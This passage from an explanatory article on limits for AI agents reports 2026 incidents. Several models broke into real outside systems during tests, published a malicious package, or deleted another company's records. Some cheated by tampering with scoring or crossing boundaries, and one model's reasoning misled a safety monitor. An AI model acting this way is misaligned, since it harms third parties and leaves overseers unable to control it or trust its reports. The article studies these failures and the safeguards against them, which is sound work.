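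Neither company has adopted the ordinary-person limit. Anthropic's comparison with a human is about how a good professional behaves, and a Claude agent with a judge's powers could in principle behave that way. Under both documents, an agent could also buy a dozen rental flats for a user who lawfully asked for them. Both are stricter than the limit on scope, though, because an agent that strays from its instructions breaks their rules even if any citizen could have done the same thing.

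### Agents that entered real systems

In 2026 both companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Anthropic described four incidents, all during tests of hacking skill in which a model had to find a secret on a fictional company's machine. Testers told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library where most Python programmers get their software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into strangers' accounts and stopped when it recognised that the accounts were real, though in most of Anthropic's reruns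 it carried on. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

Nobody had told these models which systems were off limits, and the statement about the internet was a false description rather than a prohibition, so it would be too simple to call what they did disobedience. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often in reruns that included signs that nobody had authorised the attack, so clearer instructions would have helped. Mythos 5's behaviour is more troubling because it kept writing that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Making that evidence clearer barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. Anthropic tries to prevent almost exactly this mistake in its constitution, where it asks Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal or that a safeguard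 doesn't apply.

Newer models did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

OpenAI's most serious case came in July, when its models got out of a test and compromised Hugging Face's systems, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. In September it disclosed six more cases of worrying behaviour. *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026) reports that one of its agents uploaded files to the internet without asking the user, just to obtain a citation. The ordinary-person limit would have allowed this, because any user could lawfully have uploaded her own files.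 The agent did, however, break the Model Spec's rule on scope.

In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical but had taken months to find them, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic also overlooked an incident at first, when its search of about 141,000 test records missed a batch that contained the Opus 4.6 break-in. It then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Companies with poor logs would have had no records to search.

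The clearest evidence that models break rules they have read comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI counted a model as cheating in a hacking test if it left the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, but every leading model AISI tested tried to, according to the news site The Decoder. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

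### How often agents cheat

Hacking tests are unusual, and most agents do more routine work. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models on everyday tasks that left room for cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company ran the models through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces and repeated each variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, told to free up space on a shared system, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

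Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Training can evidently make a big difference, since the best model cheated about one-eightieth as often as the worst. But an agent with a 0.8% chance of cheating on each task still has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent tasks, and at 4.1% the chance is over 98%. Low cheating rates may also depend on easy tasks. In Thaman's experiments, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, perhaps because honest solutions were harder to find.

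A narrow credential can block some of what training misses. If an agent attempts something outside its task 4.1% of the time and the bank fails to block one such attempt in twenty, about 0.2% succeed. That calculation assumes the two failures are unrelated, but they may not be, because an agent determined to finish its task may look for gaps in the bank's checks. Monitoring software can also fail along with the model it monitors. Anthropic found that its live monitors would have caught the behaviour in its incidents, but that a newer monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed Mythos 5 because that reasoning convinced the monitor that nothing was real. The bank's check on the gas bill is harder to mislead in this way because it compares the payee and the amount with the token and doesn't read the agent's reasons.
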